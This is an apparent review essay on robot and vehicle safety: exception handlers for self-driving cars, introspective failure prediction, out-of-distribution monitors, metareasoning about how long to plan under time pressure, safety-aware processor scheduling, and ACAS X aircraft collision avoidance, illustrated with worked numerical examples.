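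The results don't include how often the car mistook one kind of obstacle for another, an important omission because the system selects handlers based on its beliefs. The researchers also ran the full system on a prototype car on a real road, with a parked car, a slow-moving car and an unpredictable pedestrian. They report that it was effective but give no measurements, so the test shows that the design can run on a vehicle but gives little evidence of how reliable it is.

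The paper also offers a proof that its system is robust, meaning that some handler is guaranteed to resolve any exception on its list. The proof relies on the fact that a handler can always stop the car, which avoids a collision, and wait for the obstacle to clear. This guarantee requires every obstacle to clear eventually, but the paper defines a static obstacle as one that stays in place permanently. The proof also treats stopping as safe, which would be a poor assumption on a motorway.

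### Exceptions that nobody listed

The car's list of exceptions contains only the three kinds of obstacle, and the belief update divides all the probability among those and normal operation. If a strange object leaves the probability spread out, the car can hand control to the driver. But if the object resembles something on the list, the car may become confident of the wrong exception and run the wrong handler. In the example above, the stopped vehicle could be a delivery van with its hazard lights on, whose driver is about to step into the road. That possibility isn't on the list, so the car treats the lights as evidence of a breakdown and passes close to the van's door.

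Something similar can happen on real roads. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) describes a recall over how the company's driverless taxis handled closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections. In an earlier incident, one of the taxis tried to drive past a rolling police road block. Waymo's software is a different system, but the case would also be hard for Svegliato's car. The closest match on its list for a row of slow patrol cars is a dynamic obstacle, and its handler for dynamic obstacles passes them with caution.

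Svegliato and colleagues advise designers to write handlers for broad classes of exception, and to keep adding them so that the car needs the driver less. However, The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep running into situations they have no scripted response to as the company expands to more cities.

Human help is a weaker default than the simulation suggests, because many cars may need it at once. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) describes a December 2025 blackout that knocked out many of the city's traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the surge in requests delayed the answers, and stalled cars added to the congestion. A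 cost profile that assigns human help a fixed cost would be badly wrong on such a day.

The design also allows only one exception at a time. A dog behind a parked car presents both an erratic obstacle and a static one, and the two handlers would respond in opposite ways. Svegliato and colleagues leave exceptions that interact to future work.

### Predicting failures without a list of causes

*Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot with a short list of failure classes, which differ in how bad the outcome is. A catastrophic failure, such as a collision, ends the task even if a person intervenes. After a non-catastrophic failure, such as getting stuck behind an obstacle that isn't there, the robot can continue with help. Many different things can cause either kind, such as a blank wall or a reflective surface, and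 designers don't have to list them.

A vision system with introspective perception learns to predict its own errors. In an earlier study, *Introspective Perception* (2016), a drone that predicted its own vision failures flew an average of about 1,000 metres among trees without crashing.

Rabiee and colleagues' robot estimates distance by matching the images from two cameras, a method that often fails on surfaces without texture. During training, a separate depth camera supplies the true distances, so the robot can label its mistakes without human help. A neural network learns from these labels to flag the patches of an image where the distance estimate is probably wrong.

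A second model uses the flagged patches to predict the probability of each class of failure. One of its networks processes all the patches together, another processes each patch separately, and a prediction counts only if both networks support it. Splitting the work between two models helps because serious failures are too rare to train a network well from raw images, whereas errors in estimated distance are easy to collect.

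The planner works on a map of places joined by paths. Each path has an expected travel time and a belief about the chance of each failure, and the planner minimises expected time, including time lost to recovery. Predictions from the camera update the belief, as do actual failures. The update uses log odds, where the odds are the probability of failure divided by the probability of no failure:

new log odds = log odds from the observation + old log odds − original log odds

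This formula can overcount evidence. Suppose a path starts with a 0.01 probability of failure, and an image of a glass wall raises it to 0.3. If the robot returns and a second image also gives 0.3, the probability jumps to about 0.95, because 0.3 is far above the original 0.01 and the formula treats the two images as independent evidence. The images are not independent, just as the hospital robot's two checks with one camera were not, so the robot may avoid a usable path.

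Rabiee and colleagues compared their introspective planner with one that counts past failures on each path, and so must fail somewhere before it learns to avoid that place. In 100 simulated tasks, the introspective planner completed 97 percent and the counting planner 83 percent. The reported avoidance rates imply about 3 failures for the introspective planner and 17 for the other. On a wheeled robot, the introspective planner completed all 11 tasks in an indoor maze and all 20 on a whole floor of a building, while the counting planner completed 73 and 80 percent. The real-world samples are small, but all three comparisons favour the introspective planner, and none of the test environments had appeared in training.

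The predictor correctly identified each kind of failure more than 70 percent of the time in an unseen simulated environment. Most of its errors involved causes that looked very different from those in the training data. The robot doesn't need a list of causes, but its accuracy depends on the range of examples it has seen. A version that predicted failure directly from raw images did about as well in a familiar environment but much worse in a new one.

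Introspective perception covers failures that begin with faulty perception, but a car could measure the distance to every patrol car in a road block perfectly and still not recognize that it must stay behind them. An exception handler can cover that kind of failure if somebody has written the right one. The car could combine the two methods by treating predicted perception failures as another observation when it updates its belief about exceptions.

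### Detecting the unfamiliar, and responding to it

Much of the work in 2025 and 2026 is on detecting situations outside a system's training or intended conditions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a car developed for Europe encountering a Chinese traffic sign. Such detectors can learn from successful runs alone. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) trains one neural network to copy the outputs of another, fixed network on observations from successful runs. The copy is accurate only on observations like those, so a large gap between the two networks' outputs signals unfamiliar input.

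Unfamiliar input doesn't always lead to failure, though. *EqC* (2026) points out that a capable robot may cope with a new scene, in which case a human takeover only disrupts it, and that robots often fail in ordinary scenes because an object slips or small control errors build up. *EqC* therefore scores its detector on whether the task failed. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) also goes beyond detecting novelty, using one monitor for erratic moment-to-moment behaviour and another for lack of progress on the task.

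Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, tested two monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a parking lot. One compares the objects that different perception models detect. When the camera model classified a poster of a car as a truck and the laser-scanner model found no vehicle, the car made an emergency stop. With only two models to compare, the monitor can detect that something is wrong but can't determine which model to trust, so stopping was reasonable.

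The other monitor checks for scenes unlike the training data. It flagged a person lying in the road, and the car stopped. After the researchers retrained the perception model on that recording, it recognised the person and the monitor no longer stopped the car. This was intended, but the car now relies on its ordinary planner to brake for the person. Aslam and colleagues evaluated each monitor separately and without statistics. They have not yet validated their design's fallback, an automatic switch to a simpler perception system.

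Detecting a failure is useful only if the system can respond well to it. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) uses one general recovery procedure for every anomaly instead of a separate handler for each. The robot pauses, shifts its position slightly, and then returns to a safe state. This procedure raised success rates in the tests, but a car in moving traffic can't always pause.

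*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that works out its fallback while operating. Engineers supply general strategies, such as landing a drone on an empty flat roof. During normal flight, a model that handles images and text finds suitable roofs, and a language model lists possible dangers, such as high temperature or people nearby. A faster program then checks whether descriptions of the surroundings are unusually similar to one of those dangers.

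The best version of this fast check reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe descriptions) of 0.90 on data from a walking robot in a room under construction. The best slow reasoning model scored 0.87. Two versions of the fast check that used other text models scored 0.73 and 0.66, so its advantage depends on which text model it uses.

The speed advantage is clearer. The drone took about 6 seconds to find landing places and 4 to 16 seconds to list dangers, depending on the model, but it did both before any emergency. After an alarm, the safety check took about a hundredth of a second and planning the route took 1.3 seconds. Even 1.3 seconds could be too long for a car, which travels about 19 metres in that time at 15 metres per second. The method also depends on a separate monitor to raise the alarm and on fallback strategies that people write in advance.

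## Robots that plan against the clock: when more thinking is itself a risk

The value of computation is the gain from more reasoning minus its cost, and the examples so far have mostly treated that cost as a fixed number. For a robot in danger, the cost depends on what happens around it while it plans. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. The rover usually makes a better choice the longer it runs its planner, but computing drains the battery, and the storm may damage the rover if it plans for too long before taking precautions. The paper's other example is a space probe on its final approach to a comet. More planning makes the landing safer, but if the probe plans for too long, the comet passes out of range and the probe can't land.

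### The best time to stop

An example with invented numbers shows how the two risks combine. A search robot stands in the corridor of a burning building and plans a route past fallen debris. If it set off at once, it would have an 8 percent chance of a disabling collision, and each second of planning halves that chance. Meanwhile, the fire is weakening the ceiling, which has a 0.1 × t × (t + 1) percent chance of falling on the robot within t seconds.

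| Seconds of planning | Collision risk | Ceiling risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | 0.0% | 8.0% |
| 1 | 4.0% | 0.2% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 0.25% | 3.0% | 3.25% |
| 6 | 0.125% | 4.2% | 4.3% |

(Adding the two risks slightly overstates the total, because a robot under a fallen ceiling can't also hit the debris.)

The robot should stop planning after three seconds. The third second lowers the collision risk by 1.0 percentage point and raises the ceiling risk by 0.6, while the fourth lowers the collision risk by only 0.5 and raises the ceiling risk by 0.8. Planning for six seconds produces the safest route in the table, but the total risk is almost double the minimum. A chance constraint of 2 percent would rule out every row and leave the robot with its fallback, such as backing out the way it came.

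A moderate error in the hazard estimate adds little risk here. If the ceiling weakens twice as fast as the robot assumes, stopping at three seconds carries a total risk of 3.4 percent, compared with 3.2 percent at the best stopping time of two seconds.

A wrong assumption about how the plan improves can be much worse. Suppose the planner finds no better route in the first two seconds but finds a good one in the third, so the collision risk stays at 8 percent before dropping to 1 percent. Three seconds is still the best stopping time. But a myopic robot only compares acting now, at 8.0 percent, with planning for one more second, at 8.2 percent. It therefore sets off immediately, with more than three times the risk it would have faced by planning for three seconds.

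### A formal problem in which the world keeps moving

Lin and colleagues start from a stochastic shortest path problem, which is an MDP where the robot must reach a goal at the lowest expected total cost. They designate one action as "no operation", and the robot can run its planner only by choosing it. Depending on the setting, the robot may stay where it is during this action, or a tidal wave may carry it somewhere else.

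They then define a second MDP, the metareasoning problem. Each of its states is a pair (s, χ), where s is the state of the world and χ is the planner's configuration, meaning its complete internal state at that moment. The robot has two options in each state:

- If it acts, it takes the action that the planner currently recommends. The world moves from s to s′ with the usual probability, and χ stays the same.
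- If it plans, the planner advances from χ to χ′ while the world moves from s to s′ as it would around an idle robot.

Each option has the cost that the original problem assigns to it, so the costs of planning and acting are in the same units. A solution is a rule for choosing between the two that minimises the expected total cost of reaching the goal. Lin and colleagues prove that at least one optimal rule depends only on the current pair, so the robot doesn't need to remember how it reached that pair.

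Lin and colleagues also prove that solving the metareasoning problem takes at most polynomially longer than running the planner to completion. If the planner needs n steps, the metareasoning needs at most some fixed power of n. That can still be a large increase, since squaring a thousand steps gives a million, and they call optimal metareasoning "utterly impractical". Their proof builds the metareasoning problem by running the planner until it halts, when the robot has its finished plan and no longer needs to decide when to stop. The result also assumes that the robot knows in advance how the planner will progress, which it normally doesn't.

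### Estimating the value of one more planning step

Lin and colleagues therefore approximate the value of computation, which in their setting is the expected cost of acting now minus the expected cost of planning first. They make the myopic assumption that the robot will plan for at most one more step. The robot repeats the calculation at every step, so in practice it can keep planning.

The estimate relies on a planner called Bounded Real-Time Dynamic Programming (BRTDP), which simulates trips to the goal and keeps a lower and an upper bound on each action's expected cost. BRTDP recommends the action with the lowest upper bound. With a suitable starting point, the upper bounds only fall as the planner runs. Lin and colleagues assume that the next planning step will lower each upper bound by no more than the last step did.

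Suppose the last planning step lowered action A's upper bound by 2, to 46, and action B's by 12, to 50. The planner currently recommends A. In the better of the two versions that Lin and colleagues tested, the next step lowers each bound by the same fraction ρ of its last drop, and ρ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. B overtakes A if 50 − 12ρ is less than 46 − 2ρ. This happens when ρ is above 0.4, which has probability 0.6. Averaged over all values of ρ, the lower of the two bounds after the step is 43.2, while A's bound is 45. If the robot stays in place while it plans, the step is therefore worth 1.8 units, and the robot should take it if the loss from taking it is smaller.

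If no value of ρ would change the recommendation, the estimate is zero before the method subtracts the penalty for planning. The method compares only the two most promising actions, so its running time grows linearly with the number of actions.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 100 by 100 cells with strong winds. The robot moves up to 11 cells at a time and the wind pushes it 10. In the basic version, the robot stays put while it plans. In the "traps" version, planning or acting in the starting cell costs 100, about ten times as much as elsewhere. In the two drift versions, the wind moves the robot while it plans. The table gives the expected costs of the robot's crude starting plan and of the best possible plan. The ratio of these costs limits how much metareasoning could gain.

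| Version | Starting plan | Best plan | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, varying the cost of planning | 1,089 | 103.9 | 10.5 |
| Basic, varying the cost of acting | 767.3 | 68.1 | 11.3 |
| Traps | 979 | 113.5 | 8.6 |
| Drift, few helpful winds | 251.4 | 66 | 3.8 |
| Drift, more helpful winds | 119.4 | 66 | 1.8 |

Across 1,000 runs per condition, the method beat every baseline at all settings of the basic version. The baselines included planning for a fixed number of steps at the start and planning with a fixed probability in each cell, both of which must be retuned when the costs change. In the traps version, the method planned for one step in the high-cost cell, then moved on and did the rest elsewhere.

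Metareasoning gained little in the first drift version, where the wind blows the robot away from the goal almost everywhere. Planning for one to three steps and then acting was close to the best strategy. The metareasoning robot did well in many runs but sometimes got stuck. Whenever the wind carried it to an unfamiliar cell, it had no record of how the bounds had changed there, so it had to plan to get one. The wind then carried it to another unfamiliar cell, where it had to plan again.

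That failure matters because this version is the closest of those tested to the sandstorm and comet cases, where the danger comes from what happens during planning. The method did much better in the second drift version, where an extra band of wind blows towards the goal, so the robot could recover from a bad decision to plan. The one-step estimate is therefore safer to use where mistakes about planning time can be reversed.

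### Learning how plans improve

A performance profile could show that a robot's planner usually improves its plan sharply in the third second. But the robot can use the profile only if it can measure how good its current plan is. A route planner for a map without uncertainty can read off the length of its best route so far. A planner for an MDP often has only a rough estimate of its plan's quality, and calculating the exact figure takes time.

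Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2024), in *Stop! Planner Time*, train a neural network to decide when to stop planning without that figure. The network receives statistics about the planner, such as the number of simulated trips so far, and a short description of the problem, including the penalty for planning time. It chooses between executing the current plan and planning for another step.

The network learns to make better choices through trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. In each training episode, the researchers draw a new problem and start the planner. Each planning step adds a fixed penalty to the episode's total. When the network selects execution, the training program simulates the plan many times and adds the average penalty for carrying it out. Over many episodes, the network learns which signs suggest that a plan is worth improving, and so implicitly learns the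 performance profile.

The planner is a variant of BRTDP, and the network also controls one of its settings. When the setting is zero, the planner converges to the best plan but takes a long time. Higher values give a rough plan sooner. A robot under time pressure can therefore adjust this setting as well as how long it plans.

The researchers tested this on two kinds of problem. In one, a vehicle looks for treasure on the sea floor, where deeper treasures tend to be more valuable. The planner's results improve in jumps because it may find a route to a better treasure at any point. In the other, a car drives around a race track on a 28 by 21 grid. In both, the vehicle's attempts to accelerate fail up to 30 percent of the time. Planning could last for up to 20 steps. Each step carried a penalty between 0 and 10, and the penalty varied from problem to problem.

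One comparison method estimated the current plan's quality as the midpoint between the planner's bounds, which was quick but inaccurate, especially early on. Another evaluated the plan properly at every step, which increased the computation needed for planning by about 50 to 100 percent. On the treasure problems, both usually stopped too early. Across 1,000 unseen problems of each kind, the new method had significantly lower total costs than either. When planning time had a high cost, it planned for less time and switched to rougher, faster settings.

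Budd and colleagues left Lin and colleagues' one-step method out of the comparison because it is designed for robots that alternate between planning and acting. They add that it would have done badly, because in almost all of their problems the planner needed more than one step to produce any plan. After the first step, the method would have predicted no improvement and acted, much like the myopic robot in the burning corridor.

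The tests show that the network can trade planning time against performance, but they provide little evidence about harm, because a car that hits the wall of the race track only drops to zero speed and carries on. The method also assumes that planning happens once, before the robot moves, and that the penalty for planning time stays constant.

### Planning on the way

In *Think Fast!*, Budd and colleagues remove that restriction and let the robot return to planning after it has set off. The robot can then delay some of its planning until it has more information. For example, a robot that can't open doors can save time by checking whether a door is open before planning any route beyond it. The robot can also choose where to plan. Some underwater vehicles send their planning problems to a remote server by satellite, so they can plan only at the surface.

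The network now also receives the robot's position and the planner's estimate of how much worse off another planning step would leave the robot from there, including the effect of any drift. The researchers trained it on 10,000 problems in each of two settings and tested it on 1,000 others. In the first, a car drives on a race track with two finish lines, and an obstacle may block the nearer one, which the car finds out only when it gets there. In the second, a robot crosses a map with patches of radiation and has to keep its total exposure low, both while moving and while planning. Radiation also makes its movements fail, up to 75 percent of the time in the worst places.

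The researchers measured excess cost, which is how much a method's cost exceeds that of a perfect plan produced instantly. The table shows each method's average excess cost as a multiple of the new method's.

| Method | Race track with obstacle | Radiation map |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, plans throughout the trip | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| One-step estimate of Lin and colleagues | 1.37 | 2.4 |
| Learned, plans only at the start (the 2024 method) | 1.30 | 2.9 |
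| Best fixed share of time for planning | 1.51 | about as high as the 2024 method |

These multiples apply only to how much worse each method does than the perfect plan. If the new method did 40 percent worse than the perfect plan on the race track, the one-step method would do about 55 percent worse than that plan.

The radiation map gives the clearest evidence that reasoning about where to plan helps. In one run, the robot planned briefly at the start, walked to a spot with little radiation, and did most of its planning there. The one-step method accounts for radiation at the robot's current position, but not for the lower exposure if it plans a few metres ahead. A version of the new method that couldn't adjust the planner's settings did almost as well on this map, so most of the advantage came from looking further ahead.

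The radiation result is also more relevant to safety than the race-track ones, because the penalty is a harmful dose of radiation. However, the result is an average over simulated runs, and the method sets no limit on the dose in any single run. The method also assumes that the robot has an accurate model of its surroundings, apart from simple unknowns such as the obstacle. The network can't send the robot to a good place to plan, so the robot never visits a sheltered spot that lies off its planned route.

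The paper proves a limit on how much the robot can lose because its network receives only a summary of the situation. The loss is at most 2εCH², where ε is the largest difference in achievable cost between situations that have the same summary, C is the highest cost of one step, and H is the largest expected number of steps to the goal. For a trip with H = 80 and C = 1, an ε of 0.1 gives a limit of 1,280, although the whole trip costs at most 80 on average. The limit would be informative for this trip only if ε were below 1/160. Budd and colleagues say that ε is difficult to estimate, so the case for the method rests on the experiments.

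All these robots alternate between planning and acting, but a car in traffic has to do both at once. *Planning Time to Think* (Cserna, Ruml and Frank, 2017) compares this to a driver slowing down before a motorway exit to study the map. Suppose that staying on the motorway takes 60 minutes and the exit route takes either 50 or 70, with equal probability. Without the map, both choices average 60 minutes. If the map shows which it is, the driver takes the exit only when it is faster, and the average falls to 55. Slowing down is then worthwhile if it adds less than five minutes to the trip.

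Their algorithm, Slo'RTS, makes this calculation for each action, counting a slow action's extra duration as planning time. In simple grid worlds with irreversible turns, the robot slowed down before those turns and reached the goal sooner than it did with a conventional planner that always took the faster action. Slo'RTS minimises travel time, so it would need a separate measure of danger to judge whether slowing down in traffic is safe.

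A meta level can also choose between planners instead of choosing how long to run one. The exploring robot of Ott and colleagues switches between its planners for nearby and distant ground by estimating the probability that it can carry out each plan. The estimate depends on what the robot has seen, how risky the ground is to cross, and how the robot can move. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025), a later account of Team CoSTAR's exploration system, describes the same approach as a replacement for hand-written switching rules.

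Suppose the local plan would reveal 6 units of new ground with a 0.9 probability of success, and the distant plan 12 units with a probability of 0.4. The expected gains are 5.4 and 4.8 units, so the robot chooses the local plan. This calculation counts a failed plan as worth zero. If failure could also strand the robot, the designer would have to subtract the value of everything it could have explored afterwards. Ott and colleagues report more efficient exploration in simulation and in large tests on real robots, which is stronger evidence than the grid worlds provide, but efficiency measures task performance, not safety.

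### Dividing one computer between safety and the task

A robot usually runs several programs at once, so it has to decide which one gets the processor as well as when to stop planning. The rover with separate safety processes had the same problem. In *A Safety-Performance Metric Enabling Computational Awareness in Autonomous Robots*, Sifat, Deng and colleagues (2023) propose a single score for how well a schedule divides processor time between safety and the task.

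They define safety through timing. Designers mark certain programs, and chains of programs, as critical. Each has a time limit τ and a tolerated probability λ of exceeding it. A program meets its safety requirement if

P(response time > τ) ≤ λ

If any critical program fails this test, the schedule receives a penalty that grows with the excess probability. For example, if the tolerated probability were 5 percent and the robot's map came late 12 percent of the time, the penalty would depend on the difference of 7 percentage points. The schedule earns rewards for wider safety margins and better work on the task only when all critical programs pass. The score therefore combines chance constraints with a priority for safety over performance.

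The researchers ran five programs together on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer common in robotics. The three critical programs were a path planner, a motion controller, and one that builds a map and locates the robot in it. A fourth, non-critical program worked out the shortest tour of a set of destinations, and the researchers measured task performance by the quality of that tour. The fifth estimated depth from camera images.

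When run alone, the mapping program took from under one second to more than six, against a time limit of 1.36 seconds in the main tests. It tended to be slower when moving objects filled more of the image (a correlation of 0.61). This is a safety concern because the map tends to arrive latest when the most is moving around the robot.

Sifat and colleagues then compared 13 ways of scheduling the programs. Three had almost the same worst-case delay from one end of the chain to the other, a standard engineering measure, but only one of the three was safe by the new score. That schedule gave the mapping program higher priority than one of the other two did, which better controlled the variation in the program's running time.

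However, the score is sensitive to the designers' choices. One schedule went from unsafe to barely safe when the researchers described the mapping times with a different probability distribution. When they replaced the original rewards, which level off, with rewards that grow linearly, many unsafe schedules looked safe on average. A reward can't cancel a violation within a single measurement, but across many measurements, large rewards from the on-time ones can outweigh the penalties from the late ones. An engineer who uses the score should therefore also count the violations.

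The tests used recorded and generated data, without a moving robot. They measured whether results arrived on time, not whether they were correct, so a map that arrived on time could still leave out an obstacle. The researchers compared only existing schedules and left a scheduler that finds the best one for future work. Such a scheduler would use some of the computing time that it divides.

### Who decides how long to think about thinking?

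Metareasoning also takes time, so using time optimally would require another level of reasoning to decide how long to spend on it, and so on without end. Lin and colleagues accept this regress as an objection to optimal metareasoning because each level takes longer than the last.

In the burning corridor, even one extra level of reasoning can add more risk than it removes. Suppose that after each second of planning, the robot spends half a second working out whether to continue. Two seconds of planning then take three seconds, with a total risk of 3.2 percent. Three seconds of planning take four and a half, with a total risk of about 3.5 percent. The robot's best result is therefore 3.2 percent. A robot that always planned for exactly three seconds would have a total risk of 2.2 percent. Even a badly chosen fixed time of two or four seconds would be better than stopping after each second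 to decide whether to continue.

Designers who know both risk curves can install the three-second rule in advance, so the robot doesn't have to work out how long to plan while under time pressure. But the right time usually varies from one problem to the next, and *Think Fast!* points out that solving the metareasoning problem beforehand for every situation the robot might meet is even less feasible than solving it on the spot. A single fixed rule is easy to install, but in the race-track tests the best fixed share of planning time had about 50 percent more excess cost than the learned method.

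Learning is a compromise between the two. In his doctoral thesis on both learned methods, *Situated Decision-Making in Uncertain Environments*, Budd (2025) explains that he trains the meta level before deployment to avoid this overhead in the field. Training takes a great deal of computing, but running the trained network takes very little. The researchers still have to decide how long to train it, so the regress remains, but they can make that decision when a delay isn't dangerous. However, the network's decisions are reliable only for problems like those in its training, so a robot facing an unfamiliar hazard may get a quick answer that is badly wrong.

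The one-step estimate requires no training data, so it suits unfamiliar problems. It ends the regress with a fixed rule: the robot does one small calculation per step and never checks whether that calculation was worthwhile. Budd observes that methods that do substantial metareasoning during operation, including Lin and colleagues' method, generally don't count the time it takes. Their results may therefore look somewhat better than they would on a real robot.

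The regress objection shows that a robot can't choose its stopping time perfectly, but an imperfect choice is still useful if its benefit outweighs the time spent making it. The learned methods meet that condition in simulation. For safety, a designer would also want to limit the damage from a bad choice, and a crude limit on planning time can do this. In the 2024 experiments, for instance, the robot had to execute its plan after 20 steps. In the corridor, a maximum planning time of four seconds would stop the robot from planning until the ceiling fell, and a minimum of two seconds would stop it from rushing into the debris. Whichever whole second the meta level chose within those limits, the total risk would be at most 2.6 percent, provided that the designers had both curves right.

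## Aircraft collision avoidance: when to override the current course

An aircraft collision avoidance system has only about a minute to act, but it deals with a single kind of danger, so its designers can do nearly all of its planning years earlier, whereas the robot in the burning corridor had to plan while the ceiling weakened. The system tracks nearby aircraft and steps in when one comes too close, after airspace design and air traffic control have failed to keep the two apart. Once a second, it decides whether the current course is still safe enough or to tell the pilots to change it.

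Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. Its intended successor is the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), a family of systems for different kinds of aircraft. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) presented an early version of the ACAS X method to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Regulators have since approved ACAS X, but airliners still fly with TCAS.

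The new system has a high standard to meet. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) reports that jet traffic grew eightfold between 1970 and 2025, while the risk of a mid-air collision fell by a factor of nearly a hundred, to about one collision per 650 million flight hours.

### How TCAS decides

Both systems can issue a traffic alert, which tells the pilots to look for another aircraft, and a resolution advisory, which tells them how to avoid it, for example by climbing, descending or levelling off.

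TCAS extends each aircraft's path in a straight line. If the time to the closest approach and the expected miss distance are both small, it simulates a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilots respond after five seconds. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest vertical speed that gives enough. Many further rules compensate for sensor errors and for pilots who respond differently than assumed (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012, *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*).

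Those rules failed over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew descended on a controller's instructions. The rules didn't allow TCAS to reverse the second crew's advisory, and the aircraft collided. Engineers later fixed this case, but any change to the rules can have effects that are hard to predict. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that the next version of TCAS, 7.1, contained only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate.

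### A table computed in advance

ACAS X replaces the rules with a table of numbers. Its designers model an encounter as an MDP with up to 10 million states, which describe the positions and velocities of the aircraft. The actions are the possible advisories, including no advisory. The transition probabilities cover how the aircraft may move and how quickly the pilots may respond. A near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, has a very large penalty. Issuing an advisory has a small penalty, and reversing its direction or demanding a steeper climb adds further penalties. ACAS X therefore combines harm with the other penalties in a single total, as did the hospital robot that went through the door at full speed.

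A computer solves the MDP by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the moment of closest approach, when the penalty for each state is known. The penalty is very high if the aircraft are at the same altitude and zero if they are well apart. The program then moves one step back in time. For each state and action, it averages the penalties of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, and adds the penalty for the action itself. It stores the action with the lowest total for each state, then moves back another step.

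The model contains more possible trajectories than there are particles in the universe, but the program never lists them, because it calculates each step from the results for the step after it. In 2012, the calculation took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

In flight, ACAS X cannot determine the exact state, so it represents the possibilities as weighted samples, each a combination of positions and velocities. Every second it updates the samples from new measurements, looks them up in the table, and chooses the advisory with the lowest expected penalty across them.

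ACAS X does the hard reasoning beforehand, so it doesn't spend too long planning in an emergency. It still has to decide whether to issue an advisory now or wait. Waiting serves as a check because it provides another measurement. When two aircraft are at almost the same altitude, the table can favour a short delay to see which one ends up higher. TCAS doesn't delay in this way and may choose the wrong direction.

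Kochenderfer and colleagues also show a simplified table in which pilots always take exactly five seconds to respond. It gives no advisory in the last five seconds, because an advisory that late could not change the outcome. The full model includes a range of response times, so a late advisory can still be worth giving.

### How the cost of an alert delays it

In this invented example, the system can either alert the pilots or stay silent. Another aircraft is on course to collide with theirs in 30 seconds. In every 10-second interval, it has a one-in-two chance of turning away by itself. If it never does and the system stays silent, the aircraft collide. A collision carries a penalty of 10,000. Earlier alerts work better. The chance of a collision after an alert is 0.1 percent with 30 seconds left, 0.3 percent with 20 seconds left and 2 percent with 10 seconds left.

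Suppose an alert costs 50. Working backwards:

- At 10 seconds, alerting costs 50 + 0.02 × 10,000 = 250. Silence costs half of 10,000, or 5,000. The system alerts.
- At 20 seconds, alerting costs 50 + 30 = 80. Silence costs half of 250, or 125. The system alerts.
- At 30 seconds, alerting costs 50 + 10 = 60. Silence costs half of 80, or 40. The system waits.

The same calculation with other alert costs gives these policies:

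| Cost of an alert | Time of the alert | Encounters with an alert | Collision risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 seconds before | 100% | 0.10% |
| 50 | 20 seconds before | 50% | 0.15% |
| 200 | 10 seconds before | 25% | 0.50% |

Raising the penalty for an alert from 5 to 50 halves the number of alerts and adds 0.05 percentage points of collision risk. Raising it to 200 halves the alerts again but adds 0.35 points. Without any system, the risk would be 12.5 percent, so even the latest alert prevents most collisions. With a penalty above 4,800, the system would never alert.

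### Tuning the costs

Dynamic programming finds the best policy for whatever costs the designers choose, so badly chosen costs produce a poor policy. The first version that Holland and colleagues tested reversed its advisories nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one simulated encounter, it changed direction ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict.

ACAS X's designers raised the penalty for reversing an advisory and prohibited a second reversal by making its penalty infinite. They also raised the penalty for issuing any alert, and added one that grows with the difference between the advised vertical speed and the current one. After nine versions in fifteen months, ACAS X reversed its advisories about two-thirds less often than TCAS. It strengthened them 6 percent more often, because it tends to start with a gentle instruction and escalate if necessary. All nine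 versions had a lower collision risk than TCAS, so the designers could make alerts less disruptive without losing the safety advantage.

### Results from simulated encounters

Collisions are too rare to compare the two systems by counting them. Researchers use recorded radar tracks to build a statistical model of how aircraft meet, generate millions of encounters from it, and simulate each one with both systems. They measure safety by the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision with a system divided by the probability without it.

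| Study | Safety compared with TCAS | Alerts compared with TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Kochenderfer and colleagues | 47% lower collision risk | 40% fewer |
| Holland and colleagues | 59% lower collision risk | 59% fewer |
| EUROCONTROL, pilots follow advisories | 16–24% greater safety benefit | about 60% fewer |
| EUROCONTROL, one pilot does not | about 47% greater safety benefit | – |

The 2013 study by Holland and colleagues reports risk ratios of 3.60 percent for TCAS and 1.48 percent for ACAS X. For every 1,000 near mid-air collisions without a collision avoidance system, there would be 36 with TCAS and about 15 with ACAS X. More than half of those 15 are caused by the advisories, which move an aircraft that would otherwise have passed safely. Overriding a course therefore carries its own collision risk, in addition to disturbing the crew.

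The last two rows come from EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022), in which Europe's air traffic organisation evaluated ACAS Xa, the version for airliners. The evaluation simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours, using a model built from more than 12 million hours of European radar data. This is the best evidence of the three, because the earlier figures come from the laboratory that developed the system. Holland and colleagues also tuned the costs on the same kinds of data they used to report results, which can make a system look better than it is. But the studies used different encounters and versions of ACAS X, so the smaller gain in Europe may have other causes.

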